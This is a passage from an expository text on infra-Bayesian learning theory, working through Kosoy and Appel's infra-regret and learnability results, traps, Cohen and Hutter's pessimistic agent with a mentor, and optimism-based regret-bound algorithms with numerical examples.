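A single low payment from R refutes Promising, but evidence is often less clear. A reader gave Appel the example of an agent that suspects whoever chooses the odd bits of a sequence slightly favours 1. Appel expected the agent to bet now and then, and to stop if it kept losing.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 odd bits, and the agent can bet that each one will be 1, winning or losing one point per bet. One hypothesis, Biased, has a probability of 0.1 and says that each odd bit has at least a 0.6 chance of being 1, whatever has happened before. Under the other hypothesis, Free, the odd bits could be anything. The agent considers betting every time until it is 5 points down, then stopping for good.

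Under Free, the most it can lose is 5. Under Biased, the chance of ever falling 5 points behind is at most (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, and the agent expects to win at least 174 points. The mixture is therefore about

0.1 × 174 − 0.9 × 5 = 12.9,

compared with 0 for never betting. A limit of 4 or 6 points would be slightly worse.

Suppose the agent loses its first three bets. Every environment in Biased gave each loss a probability of at most 0.4, so λ is now at most 0.064 throughout the set. The evidence now counts against Biased, but the agent still bets. Under Free, its plan already allowed for a loss of 5 points, so losing two more can't lower the score. Under Biased, continuing to bet still raises the score a little, which makes it the better choice.

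After five straight losses, the agent stops betting. Risking a sixth loss would lower the score under Free by a full point, which would lower the mixture by 0.9. Under Biased, λ is now at most about 0.01, so even winning the 199 points that the remaining 995 bets are worth on average in the worst environment would add only about 0.2 to the mixture. The losses have not refuted Biased, since five in a row are quite possible under it.

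Under Free, Nature could keep the agent betting to the end by alternating its wins and losses. But it would have to let the agent win as often as it lost, so the agent would break even.

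## What is proved about learning, and why traps defeat it

In the two-machine game, the testing policy's infra-regret never exceeds half a point, so its loss per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. More generally, Kosoy and Appel proved in their original series that if an agent's hypotheses are learnable and it follows the mixture rule, then given enough time it does almost as well per round as an agent that knew from the start which hypothesis to use. However, hypotheses often stop being learnable when a single wrong action may do permanent damage.

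### Infra-regret and learnable classes

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the game lasts T rounds. Write V(π, H) for the guaranteed value of policy π under hypothesis H, and V*(H) for the highest value that any policy guarantees there. The infra-regret per round is

r(π, H) = [V*(H) − V(π, H)] / T,

which always lies between 0 and 1. For the policy of playing S throughout, it stays at 0.3 under Promising, however long the game.

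A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a sequence of policies, one for each horizon T, such that for every hypothesis H in the class

r(π_T, H) → 0 as T → ∞.

The policy may depend on the game's length T but not on which hypothesis is true. The definition requires no particular rate of convergence, and the infra-regret may approach zero far more slowly under some hypotheses than under others. If rewards are discounted instead, there is one policy for each discount factor γ, multiplication by 1 − γ replaces division by T, and the limit is taken as γ → 1.

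Promising and Open form a learnable class, because the testing policy works for both. An infinite list of hypotheses H₁, H₂, … is learnable if every finite part of it is. For each n, some sequence of policies learns the first n hypotheses, so beyond some horizon T_n its infra-regret is below 1/n under all of them. We make each horizon longer than the last and use the nth sequence for games between T_n and T_{n+1} rounds long. As the games get longer, n grows and the first n hypotheses eventually include any given one, so its infra-regret goes to zero.

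### The learning theorem

A prior is non-dogmatic if it gives every hypothesis in the class a probability above zero. Kosoy and Appel prove that if a countable class is learnable and the prior is non-dogmatic, then the policies with the highest mixture values learn the class.

The proof is short. For any policy π, average its infra-regret per round over the prior:

r̄(π) = ζ₁ × r(π, H₁) + ζ₂ × r(π, H₂) + …

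The policy with the highest mixture value is also the one with the lowest average infra-regret.

Since the class is learnable, some sequence of policies ρ_T has infra-regret that goes to zero under each hypothesis. The average of this infra-regret over the prior also goes to zero. The prior probabilities add up to one, so for any ε > 0 there is an N such that the hypotheses after H_N have a combined probability below ε/2. They add less than ε/2 to the average, because infra-regret per round is never above 1. Only N hypotheses remain, so beyond some horizon ρ_T has infra-regret below ε/2 under all of them. These also add less than ε/2, so the whole average is below ε.

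Now let π_T be the policy with the highest mixture value. Its average infra-regret is no higher than that of ρ_T, so it goes to zero too. No term in the average is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. This means that ζᵢ × r(π_T, Hᵢ) ≤ r̄(π_T), or

r(π_T, Hᵢ) ≤ r̄(π_T) / ζᵢ.

The probability ζᵢ stays fixed while the average goes to zero, so the infra-regret under Hᵢ goes to zero, which completes the proof.

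The last step shows why the prior must be non-dogmatic. If ζᵢ is zero, the agent's infra-regret under Hᵢ adds nothing to the average, so it could be anything. For example, an agent that gives Promising a probability of zero plays S forever.

A very small probability is enough for the theorem, but it may change what the agent does only in a very long game. If Promising has a probability of one in a million, the agent plays only S in any game of up to about 1.67 million rounds, and in a longer game it plays R in the first round. If R is good, playing only S gives up at least 0.3 a round. Both behaviours are consistent with the theorem, which concerns only the limit.

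### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the true environment belongs to hypothesis H. The agent's expected total reward there can't be lower than its guaranteed value under H, so its average reward per round is at least

V*(H)/T − r(π_T, H).

The agent earns at least what it could have guaranteed by knowing that H was true, minus an amount that goes to zero as the game gets longer.

When several hypotheses are true at once, as Promising and Open are if R gives a reward of 0.9 every round, the guarantee holds for each of them. Open guarantees only 0.5 a round, but Promising guarantees 0.8. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that an agent with low infra-regret under every hypothesis will therefore take advantage of a world that isn't hostile. Its average reward will be close to or above the highest value that any true hypothesis guarantees.

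Kosoy gives this as the reason for using the worst case inside each hypothesis. A reader suspected that the theory would work just as well if the agent assumed the best case, and Kosoy replied that this would provide no comparable guarantee. Under Open, for example, an agent that assumed the best case would play R throughout because R might yield 1 point every round. It would assume a total of 100 points but could get 0.

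Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee one might want can take this form. Suppose a designer has a scale of increasingly strict requirements, each setting a minimum expected reward for every environment, and wants the policy that meets the strictest requirement possible. Under mild assumptions, that policy is the maximin policy for a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

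The guarantee does not ensure that the agent earns close to the best reward available in the true environment. Suppose R pays 0.79 every round, so Promising is false and Open is true. The testing policy plays R once, sees a payment below 0.8, and plays S from then on. Over 100 rounds it earns 50.29, whereas playing R throughout would have earned 79. The shortfall is about 0.29 a round however long the game lasts, yet the agent's infra-regret under Open is at most half a point in total.

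The agent would do better with a finer list of hypotheses. Suppose it also has one hypothesis that R yields at least 0.6 every round and another that R yields at least 0.7. The four hypotheses are learnable together, because a policy that plays R until it yields less than 0.6, and then plays S, has an infra-regret of at most 0.5 under each. With a non-dogmatic prior, the agent is guaranteed almost 0.7 a round in a long game. The theorem is therefore more useful when some true hypothesis fits the world more closely.

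Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the guaranteed value, not against the best fixed policy for what actually happened, which is the usual comparison in the study of adversarial environments. They cite an earlier theorem about problems in which actions affect what the agent faces later. In some of these problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode, whatever the algorithm. An algorithm can still have low regret against the guaranteed value.

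They also compare their approach with a more common remedy for false models, which adds to the regret bound a per-round loss that depends on how far the model is from reality. That remedy usually requires the model to be roughly right everywhere, but realistic approximations are often good in some regions and useless in others. A hypothesis that leaves open what happens in those other regions avoids the problem. In one of their examples, a household robot can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well with fixed probabilities, but can describe the people around it only with a set of distributions. Those people's behavior may also depend on what the robot did earlier. The guarantee allows for this because nature may choose differently in every round and react to the whole history.

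Low infra-regret still leaves room for some foolish behaviour, especially when the world turns out better than a hypothesis requires.

### Bandits with a credal set for each action

The theorem is useful only if there are interesting learnable classes. The simplest ones consist of infra-bandits, in which each action has its own credal set of outcome distributions. In each round the agent chooses an action, nature chooses any distribution from that action's set, and the outcome is drawn from that distribution. The sets never change, but nature's choices can depend on everything that has happened. Kosoy describes this as a two-player zero-sum game and measures regret against the game's value. Promising and Open are infra-bandits.

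Every class of infra-bandits with a given finite set of actions is learnable. In the proof, an action's floor is the lowest expected reward in its set, and the best action is the one with the highest floor, c. An agent that knows the sets can guarantee an expected reward of c per round by always playing the best action. It can't guarantee more, because the rewards may always come from the worst distribution in the set of whichever action it plays. So a policy learns the class if its guaranteed expected reward per round approaches c, whatever the sets are.

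To do this, an agent with K actions and T rounds can first play every action m times, then in each later round play the action with the highest average reward so far.

Consider the rewards from the best action. Nature may vary their distribution in response to the agent's history, so they need not be independent, and the ordinary law of large numbers doesn't apply. But given everything that has happened before, the expected reward from each play is still at least c. The difference between each reward and its expected value is therefore like the result of a fair bet, even though nature chooses a new bet each time. A running total of fair bets is a martingale, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far it is likely to stray. After n plays, the chance that the best action's average is below c − ε is at most

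exp(−2nε²).

The agent plays the best action at least m and at most T times, so the chance that that action's average reward is ever below c − ε after the first stage is at most T × exp(−2mε²). Kosoy notes that the same inequality extends results on ordinary bandits to rewards whose distributions change with the history, though with worse constants.

Suppose this unlikely event does not happen. Whenever the agent chooses an action in the second stage, that action has an average of at least c − ε, because otherwise the best action would have had a higher average. Look at the last time the agent chooses a particular action. Up to then, the action has earned at least c − ε per play, so the last play can leave it at most one point short. An action that the agent never chooses in the second stage has only its m trial plays, so it falls short by at most m points. Adding up all K actions, the agent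 earns at least

(c − ε) × T − K × m.

If the unlikely event does happen, the agent loses at most one point a round. Its infra-regret per round is therefore at most

ε + Km/T + T × exp(−2mε²).

With two machines, a million rounds, 10,000 trial plays of each machine and an ε of 0.035, this comes to about 0.055. If m grows like the square root of T and ε shrinks like T^(−1/8), all three terms go to zero as T grows. The bound is the same for every infra-bandit with K actions, so this one sequence of policies learns all of them, including classes too large to list.

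Nature gains no more by offering this agent high early rewards than it did by imitating Promising. If R gives a reward of 1 for a thousand rounds and then 0, the agent keeps playing R until R's average reward falls to 0.5, the reward S gives each round. By then, the agent has received as much from R as it would have from S.

An agent that doesn't know the length of the game can play in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, restarting its policy for each one. Appel and Kosoy mention this doubling trick for their own algorithm. The average infra-regret still goes to zero, and this also gives learnability for discounted rewards as γ approaches 1.

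### When actions have lasting effects

In an infra-bandit, an action doesn't affect which sets nature can choose from later. Actions have lasting effects in most real problems, and Kosoy also has a theorem for a class of these, called infra-POMDPs, which extend partially observable Markov decision processes. The world is in one of several states, which the agent can't see directly. Each combination of state and action has a credal set of distributions over the next state. Nature picks a distribution from this set, the world moves to a state drawn from that distribution, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state.

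An infra-POMDP is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that takes the world from the first to the second with probability 1, whatever nature does within its sets. Kosoy's theorem is that any class of communicating infra-POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable. No proof appears to have been published, so this result has weaker support than the one for infra-bandits.

The published regret bounds, proved by Appel and Kosoy, cover only problems that are divided into episodes of fixed length and have a finite number of states and actions. Each episode is like one round of a bandit problem in which the agent chooses a complete policy for the episode and the outcome is everything that happens in it. A disastrous choice can ruin only the episode in which the agent makes it.

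Kosoy has outlined a simpler argument for a finite list of hypotheses about such episodes. Each hypothesis is an arm of a bandit, and playing that arm means following the best policy for that hypothesis during one episode. If a hypothesis is true, the expected reward of its arm in every episode is at least the value that the hypothesis guarantees. Standard algorithms do nearly as well as the best arm even when an adversary sets the rewards, so an agent that uses one will learn the class.

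Kosoy thought it "rather clear" that something like the absence of traps is enough for learnability. In a communicating world the agent can always recover from a mistake, and an episodic world resets after each episode. Either way, the agent loses a limited number of points per mistake, and this loss becomes negligible in a long enough game.

### How a trap changes the calculation

The simplest trap is a choice between two doors. In one environment, the left door gives a reward of 1 in every round and the right door gives 0. In another, the rewards are swapped. The agent chooses once and cannot go back. If it goes left with probability q, its regret per round is 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. These add up to 1, so no policy has low regret in both. A single environment is also an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, so this pair is not learnable in infra-Bayesian theory either.

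To show how a possible trap affects an agent's willingness to explore, we add a third hypothesis, Fatal, to the two-machine game. Under Fatal, S gives a reward of 0.5 until the agent first plays R, but that first play may permanently end all reward from both machines. Promising has probability 0.1, Fatal has probability d, and Open has the remaining 0.9 − d.

Compared with playing S throughout, the testing policy gains 0.3T under Promising and loses 0.5 under Open. Under Fatal, it loses everything S would have paid, which is 0.5T. So the agent tests R if

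0.1 × 0.3T > (0.9 − d) × 0.5 + d × 0.5T.

Over 100 rounds, this requires d to be below 5.15%. The limit is 1.6% for 20 rounds and 5.9% for 1,000, and it never exceeds 6%. Waiting before the test doesn't help, because the possible gain under Promising shrinks along with the possible loss under Fatal.

Without Fatal, the agent could lose at most half a point by testing R. With Fatal, the loss and the benefit both grow in proportion to the length of the game. In the long run the agent tests R only if Promising is more than 5/3 times as probable as Fatal. If d is 7%, it never tries R, and its infra-regret under Promising stays at 0.3 a round. If d is 5%, it tries R in any game of 100 rounds or more, and its infra-regret under Fatal is 0.5 a round.

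No other policy can do well under both hypotheses. For any policy, let f be the expected fraction of the game that remains when it first plays R, counting that round. The fraction is zero if the policy never plays R. Promising and Fatal allow the same observations until R is first played, so f is the same under both. The policy's infra-regret per round is at least 0.3 × (1 − f) under Promising and at least 0.5 × f under Fatal. The larger of these bounds is smallest when they are equal, which happens at f = 0.375, where both are 0.1875. So every policy has an infra-regret of at least 0.1875 per round under at least one of the two hypotheses, and any class that contains both is unlearnable.

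This happens only if the damage is permanent. Suppose that under Fatal the first play of R stops both machines for only 1,000 rounds, so the agent loses 500 points. Even if Fatal has a probability of 0.5 and Open has 0.4, the agent tests R in any game of more than 8,340 rounds. The agent can assign a much higher probability to a temporary disaster than to a permanent one and still explore, provided the game is long enough.

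The effect of a trap also depends on how environments are grouped into hypotheses. If we add the fatal environments to Open instead of making them a separate hypothesis, Open guarantees nothing to an agent that tries R. The agent then tests R only if Promising has a probability above 62.5%, however long the game is. But a trap discourages exploration only when the agent has an alternative that it considers safe. If Open also allowed S to end all reward, Open would no longer affect the choice, just as the meteor hypothesis doesn't, and the agent would play R.

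This problem also affects ordinary Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent faces the same inequality if it assigns probability 0.1 to R giving a reward of 0.8 every round, d to R being fatal, and the rest to R giving a reward of 0. Both agents have to decide by their priors, and living longer doesn't correct a bad prior, because the only observation that could correct it may come from an action that ends all reward.

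Kosoy accordingly regards infra-Bayesianism as largely independent of the problem of traps. It is meant to help when the true environment is not among the agent's precise hypotheses. An agent can have that problem without facing any traps, or face traps in a world it can describe exactly. I think this is right about the theorems, since the learnability condition excludes traps in much the same way for Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents. But an agent in a world too complicated to model often cannot rule out traps, so in practice it is likely to face both problems.

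### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses worst-case reasoning for the opposite purpose, to stop an agent from trying dangerous new things. The agent has a countable list of precise world-models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then considers the policy with the highest guaranteed value over those models. The closer β is to 1, the more models the agent includes and the more pessimistic it is.

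The agent uses the probabilities only to decide which models to consider. Suppose it has three models of R. In the first, which has a probability of 0.9, R gives a reward of 0.8 every round. In the second, with a probability of 0.06, R is fatal, and in the third, with a probability of 0.04, R gives 0.1 every round. If β is 0.8, the agent considers only the first model and plays R. If β is 0.95, it also considers the fatal model and plays S, despite the high probability that R is good. An infra-Bayesian agent that treated the three models as separate hypotheses would play R. Over 100 rounds, it would gain 27 points on average from the first model and lose about 3 from the other two.

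Since a pessimistic agent might never explore, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent sometimes lets the mentor choose the next action. To decide when, it randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor, each according to its current probabilities, and calculates the reward it would get by following that mentor in that world. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own guaranteed value by more than a random positive amount, or if its guaranteed value is zero.

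In the example with β = 0.95, suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would play R. Following the mentor is worth 0.8 per round in the first model, and the agent's own guaranteed value is 0.5 per round. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, it is below the difference of 0.3 with probability 0.15. The agent draws the first model nine times out of ten, so it defers in 13.5% of rounds and will probably do so within the first ten. When the mentor plays R and R yields 0.8, this refutes the other two models, and the agent plays R by itself from then on.

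Three results hold if the true environment and the mentor's true policy are both on the agent's lists. With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's, and the chance of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also improve on the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

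The third result is about safety, and it applies to any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has caused it first. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even know that it is possible.

The proof relies on a world-model like Fatal. For any event E, the true environment has a twin that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until E happens, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models that the agent considers. Any policy about to cause E then has a guaranteed value of zero, so the agent either finds something better to do or defers to the mentor. The agent's list must contain these twins, so Cohen and Hutter include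 every model up to some level of computational difficulty. The result therefore covers only events that are easy enough to detect by computation.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Let w be the prior probability of the true environment and k the ratio of the twin's probability to it. The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β) / (k × w).

If w is 1% and k is one tenth, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would make the true environment much more probable by the time the agent takes over.

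The two designs are cautious about different things. Kosoy's agent assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open, so its guarantee holds even without an exact model of the world. But it weighs the risk of a trap against the possible gain, and will accept a 5% risk of losing everything if the odds are good enough. Cohen and Hutter's agent won't take that risk on its own, whatever the gain, as long as it considers the fatal model plausible. Its guarantees require the true environment to be on its list and the mentor to explore safely. Pessimism won't protect the agent if R is fatal and the mentor doesn't know it. If the mentor never plays R, the agent may never learn that R is good.

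Cohen and Hutter don't prove a regret bound, and they point out that traps make one impossible in general environments. Finding the best attainable standard for those environments is an open problem. A mentor can make a bound possible in narrower settings. They cite a 2019 result by Kosoy for an agent that may face traps but has an expert mentor and a finite list of models containing the true one. Kosoy has said there might be a way to merge both approaches, since both use the maximin rule.

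## Algorithms with proved regret bounds explore by optimism

The policy with the highest mixture value does well in a long enough game, but an agent can rarely find it. In a game with two actions and two possible observations per round, a ten-round policy specifies an action for each of 1,023 possible runs of observations, so there are 2^1023 deterministic policies to compare. The two-machine game has a simple solution, but most problems do not.

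Kosoy and Appel have proved regret bounds without a prior, but only for algorithms that never compute the mixture. These algorithms also explore, but their exploration comes from optimism instead.

### Optimism between hypotheses, pessimism inside them

The idea comes from ordinary bandit problems, where each machine has a fixed distribution of rewards. A standard algorithm there is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the game lasts T rounds, UCB gives a machine that it has played t times the score

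average reward so far + 2 × √(ln T / t)

and plays the machine with the highest score. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a machine with an average of 0.5 over 2,500 plays scores 0.62. One with an average of 0.1 over only 100 plays scores 0.71, so UCB plays it next. Kosoy explains why this works. If the optimistic score is accurate, the agent has found a very good machine. If it isn't, the agent learns something that lowers the score, and this can't happen very often.

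An infra-Bayesian version applies the same idea to hypotheses. The agent discards every hypothesis that the data have refuted and picks the remaining one with the highest guaranteed value. It follows the maximin policy for that hypothesis until the data refute it, then picks again. The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but it assumes the worst within the hypothesis it has picked.

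As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, the hypothesis it picks guarantees at least as much reward as the true one. If the agent gets that much, it has no infra-regret. If it keeps getting less, that is evidence against the hypothesis it picked. So the agent can accumulate infra-regret only while it is gathering the evidence to discard a hypothesis.

In the two-machine game, Promising guarantees 0.8 a round and Open guarantees 0.5. The optimist therefore plays R until R pays less than 0.8, and then plays S. This is the same as the testing policy, but the optimist follows it no matter how improbable Promising is. Over 100 rounds, the mixture agent tests R only if Promising has a probability above 1.6%.

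Optimism lowers the mixture value only slightly here. If Promising has a probability of 0.1%, the testing policy's mixture value is 0.47 points below that of playing S throughout. The optimist's infra-regret never exceeds 0.5, while the mixture agent's is 30 if Promising is true.

Optimism can lose more points when a hypothesis takes many plays to refute. Suppose we replace Promising with Late, under which R gives 0 points the first 40 times the agent plays it and 1 point each time after that. Over 100 rounds, always playing R guarantees 60 points under Late, which beats the 50 guaranteed under Open, so the optimist plays R. If R never gives any points, the agent finds this out on the 41st play and finishes with 29.5 points. A mixture agent would take this risk only if Late had a probability above 67%. The loss of 20.5 points would hardly matter in a much longer game, so an algorithm can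 lose this much and still satisfy a bound on long-run regret.

With traps, the loss doesn't become negligible. The mixture agent stops testing R once it assigns enough probability to Fatal, the hypothesis that the first play of R may end all reward. The optimist plays R even if Fatal is 99% probable, because Promising still guarantees more. I would not want to use optimism in a world where a single mistake could be permanent, and the published bounds don't cover such worlds.

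### An algorithm for infinitely many actions

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy turns this idea into an algorithm for problems with too many actions to try one by one. In one example, a doctor chooses a patient's doses of several drugs each month and sees which of three symptoms, A, B and C, the patient has. Studies have established how the chance of A depends on the doses, except for one unknown number that varies between patients. They have also established how the chance of C depends on the doses and on whether A and B are present, except for four more unknown numbers. Symptom B is hard to predict and may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands.

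A hypothesis here assigns a value to each of the five unknown numbers. For each combination of doses, it allows every distribution over symptoms that gives A and C the chances it specifies, and leaves B open. An optimistic doctor assumes that the patient responds to the drugs as well as the records still allow, but that B will follow whatever pattern does the most harm.

The algorithm, called IUCB (imprecise UCB), works in cycles:

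1. It picks the remaining hypothesis with the highest guaranteed value, and the best action for that hypothesis.
2. It repeats this action and averages the outcomes, until the average is precise enough to shrink the set of remaining hypotheses substantially.
3. It discards every hypothesis that is too far from fitting the average. After τ repetitions, "too far" means further than η/√τ, where η is a constant that sets how cautious the algorithm is about discarding.

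The algorithm needs the repetitions because outcomes are random. One low payment refutes Promising, but one month with symptom A refutes very little. Kosoy proves that after a limited number of cycles, the remaining hypotheses are so similar, in the directions that matter, that confusing them adds almost no regret.

The result is a bound on expected infra-regret over T rounds, which holds under every hypothesis in the class:

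Õ(κ × D² × W^(5/6) × √T / s + D² × C).

The symbol Õ means that the formula leaves out constant factors and powers of logarithms. D is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, and W is the number of independent linear equations that a hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome of an action. C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The other two quantities depend on the geometry of the problem:

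- κ is the largest size of any vector that represents a hypothesis, on a scale that measures how strongly its equations respond to outcomes. It behaves like a condition number, so it is large when some differences between hypotheses are much harder to detect than others.
- s, the sine, measures the angle at which a hypothesis's equations cut through the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. It lies close to 0 when an average outcome can almost satisfy the equations and still be far from anything the hypothesis allows.

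The number of actions does not appear in the formula because the algorithm only takes actions that are best for some hypothesis. The factor √T means the loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the agent needs about four times as many rounds to halve it.

The doctor's problem has a favourable geometry, with s equal to 1 and κ at most 12. W is 5, and D is 10 because each unknown number takes two coordinates. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the agent can lose at most 2 points a month. Kosoy also gives a version of the theorem with explicit constants for problems with finitely many outcomes. Using these values, I calculate that its bound falls below 2 points a month only after more than ten trillion months. The algorithm may well do far better than its bound, so the theorem is useful for understanding how the loss grows but not for predicting how a real patient would fare.

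Some of the dependence on these quantities is unavoidable. An older result shows that every algorithm for ordinary linear bandits, a special case of this setting, must sometimes lose an amount proportional to D√T. Kosoy shows that in any upper bound of the form f(1/s) × √T, f must grow at least almost as fast as the square root of 1/s, and that in any of the form g(κ) × √T, g must grow at least as fast as the cube root of κ. It is not known whether W has to appear.

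The proof also requires hypotheses to fix certain averages exactly, as in "symptom A has a 20% chance at this dose". A hypothesis that only sets a minimum, such as "this action's average reward is at least 0.8", doesn't meet this requirement. Kosoy found that classes of such inequalities often have poor regret bounds. In one family of examples, where each hypothesis places the expected outcome on one side of a plane in n dimensions, every algorithm's regret grows at least in proportion to T^((n−3)/(n−1)). With n = 21 this is T^0.9, which is close to no learning at all. These examples have infinitely many actions, so they don't contradict the earlier result that every class of infra-bandits with a fixed finite set of actions is learnable. But minimum guarantees, which seem the most natural thing to say about an action, can be hard to learn from when there are many actions.

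Regret can also grow much more slowly than √T. Suppose the agent is wrongly following an optimistic hypothesis, and its action is not the best one under the true hypothesis. Kosoy proves a regret bound proportional to ln T / g if the outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for any such action are always at least a distance g apart. When T grows from a thousand to a million, √T grows about 32-fold, while ln T doubles. The condition fails whenever one hypothesis lies inside the other, as Promising lies inside Open, because nature can then always choose an outcome that fits both.

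Kosoy does not consider how much computation IUCB needs. In every cycle, IUCB has to find the best guaranteed value over all the remaining hypotheses and all possible actions, and nobody has shown how to do this efficiently in general. The best choice of η depends on the length of the game, so the agent needs to know that length in advance.

### Weighing regret against information

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm adapts Estimations to Decisions, a method from ordinary reinforcement learning, and doesn't commit to the most optimistic hypothesis. In each round, an estimator forecasts the outcome of every action. The agent then chooses a probability for each action so that it can detect any remaining hypothesis that guarantees much more than the agent expects to earn.

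To see how this works, write q for the agent's probabilities over actions. For each hypothesis, calculate

(best guaranteed value under the hypothesis) − (forecast reward under q) − γ × (information under q).

The information is the average squared distance between the forecast for the agent's action and the nearest distribution the hypothesis allows. Appel and Kosoy use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. The number γ sets how much reward a unit of information is worth. The agent picks the q that minimizes the largest of these values.

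Suppose the estimator forecasts that R pays 0, and the agent plays R with probability q. Under Promising the formula gives

0.8 − 0.5 × (1 − q) − γq = 0.3 + 0.5q − γq,

because the forecast and Promising share no outcomes for R. Under Open it gives 0.5q, because Open allows the forecast. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at q = 0.3/γ.

The algorithm sets γ according to the length of the game and the allowed chance of failure. For two hypotheses, 100 rounds and a 10% chance of failure, γ is about 2, so the agent plays R with a probability of about 15%. Over 10,000 rounds, γ is about 20 and the probability is 1.5%. The agent can spread out its tests in a longer game because it has more time to notice a mistake. If the forecast reward for R were 0.8, the agent would play R every time.

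This agent is less committed to R than the optimist, who would play R in every round until the data refuted Promising. But it measures its shortfall against the best guarantee under any remaining hypothesis, so it keeps testing R even when the forecast for R is bad.

The estimator needs some pessimism because it can match a true hypothesis and still keep overestimating rewards. Suppose that, under a true hypothesis, an action's reward is at least 0.7. If the reward is in fact always 0.8 and the estimator keeps forecasting 0.9, the forecast never conflicts with the hypothesis, so checking it against the hypothesis would never reveal the error. In ordinary learning, an estimator that matches the true hypothesis can't overestimate rewards for long.

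Appel and Kosoy solve this with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecast conflicts with it. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits whenever the forecast overestimates the reward. The estimator sets its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then make unlimited profits, which limits both kinds of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared distance between the forecasts and any true hypothesis is at most ln(2n/δ), where n is the number of hypotheses, and the total overestimate of rewards grows no faster than √T.

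The regret bound for the whole algorithm is

2T × dec + α + 2Tδ,

where α is the limit on the total overestimate and δ is the chance that the estimator's limits fail. The quantity dec, short for "decision-estimation coefficient", is the largest shortfall per round that the agent may have to accept when its forecasts are accurate to within a given error ε. It measures how hard a class of hypotheses is to act on, apart from how hard the hypotheses are to estimate. The permitted error shrinks like 1/√T as the game gets longer. If dec shrinks in proportion to ε, as it does in the two-machine example, this part of the regret grows like √T.

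Appel and Kosoy also prove a converse, that if dec shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^p for any fixed p under 1. The coefficient therefore separates the classes an agent can learn at such a rate from those it can't, provided the agent can also estimate them well enough. It doesn't determine the rate, though. When dec shrinks like the square root of ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like T^(1/2).

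For Kosoy's linear problems, the method reduces the factor D² in the regret bound to D. This matches the known dependence on dimension for ordinary linear bandits, so learning sets of distributions instead of single ones need not make regret grow faster with dimension. This result is about how much data an agent needs, not how much computation. Appel and Kosoy give an explicit estimator for finite problems, but say their algorithm for multi-step problems is not computationally efficient.

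### Problems where the state changes

In Kosoy's infra-POMDPs, actions change the state of the world. The online series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a simpler, related model, the supra-MDP, in which the agent can see that state. A supra-MDP is a Markov decision process (MDP) with credal sets in place of single transition probabilities. Researchers in other fields call much the same thing a robust MDP, or describe it as a game in which an opponent picks a distribution from the set at each step.

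*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, a post in the series, uses the example of a Sumatran tiger population that is either extant or locally extinct. We add numbers here to show how an agent plans when it knows the sets. Suppose the tigers survive each year with a probability between 0.9 and 0.99 if the agent protects them, and between 0.6 and 0.95 if it doesn't. The agent gains 1 for each year they survive and loses 0.2 for each year it protects them. In the last year, protection guarantees an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and doing nothing guarantees 0.6, so the agent protects them. With two years left, protection guarantees 0.9 × (1 + 0.7) − 0.2 = 1.33 and doing nothing guarantees 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02. The agent works backwards in this way to the first year.

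Learning is harder, because the agent doesn't know the sets. Appel and Kosoy study it in episodes of L steps, with n states, k actions and T episodes. They assume that nature can always hold the expected reward for the rest of an episode to at most 1. Their algorithm's infra-regret is then at most

Õ(L × √(n³ × k × T)).

The best earlier bound, from work on learning to play against an unknown opponent, grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T but depends less on the number of states. With rewards scaled the same way in both results, the older bound is Õ(L × (nk)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)). For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only after about 40 million episodes. The older algorithm may therefore have the better guarantee in many practical cases.

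The factor n³ is also a reason to describe the world with fewer states. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* discusses how a supra-MDP can replace a detailed MDP by merging states. The agent is then agnostic about the finer dynamics but still has a guarantee for the full problem. Merging 100 states into 10 would reduce the bound above by a factor of about 32. But the agent has to assume the worst about the merged details, so the value it can guarantee may fall.

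In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, Wei proves a regret bound for continuous play, without episodes, against an opponent who may change strategy over time. The bound depends on the diameter of the game, a measure of how readily play moves between its states. If nobody can reintroduce the tigers after a local extinction, an agent can never return from "extinct" to "extant", so the bound doesn't help. An episodic bound would apply only if the agent got a new tiger population at the start of each episode.

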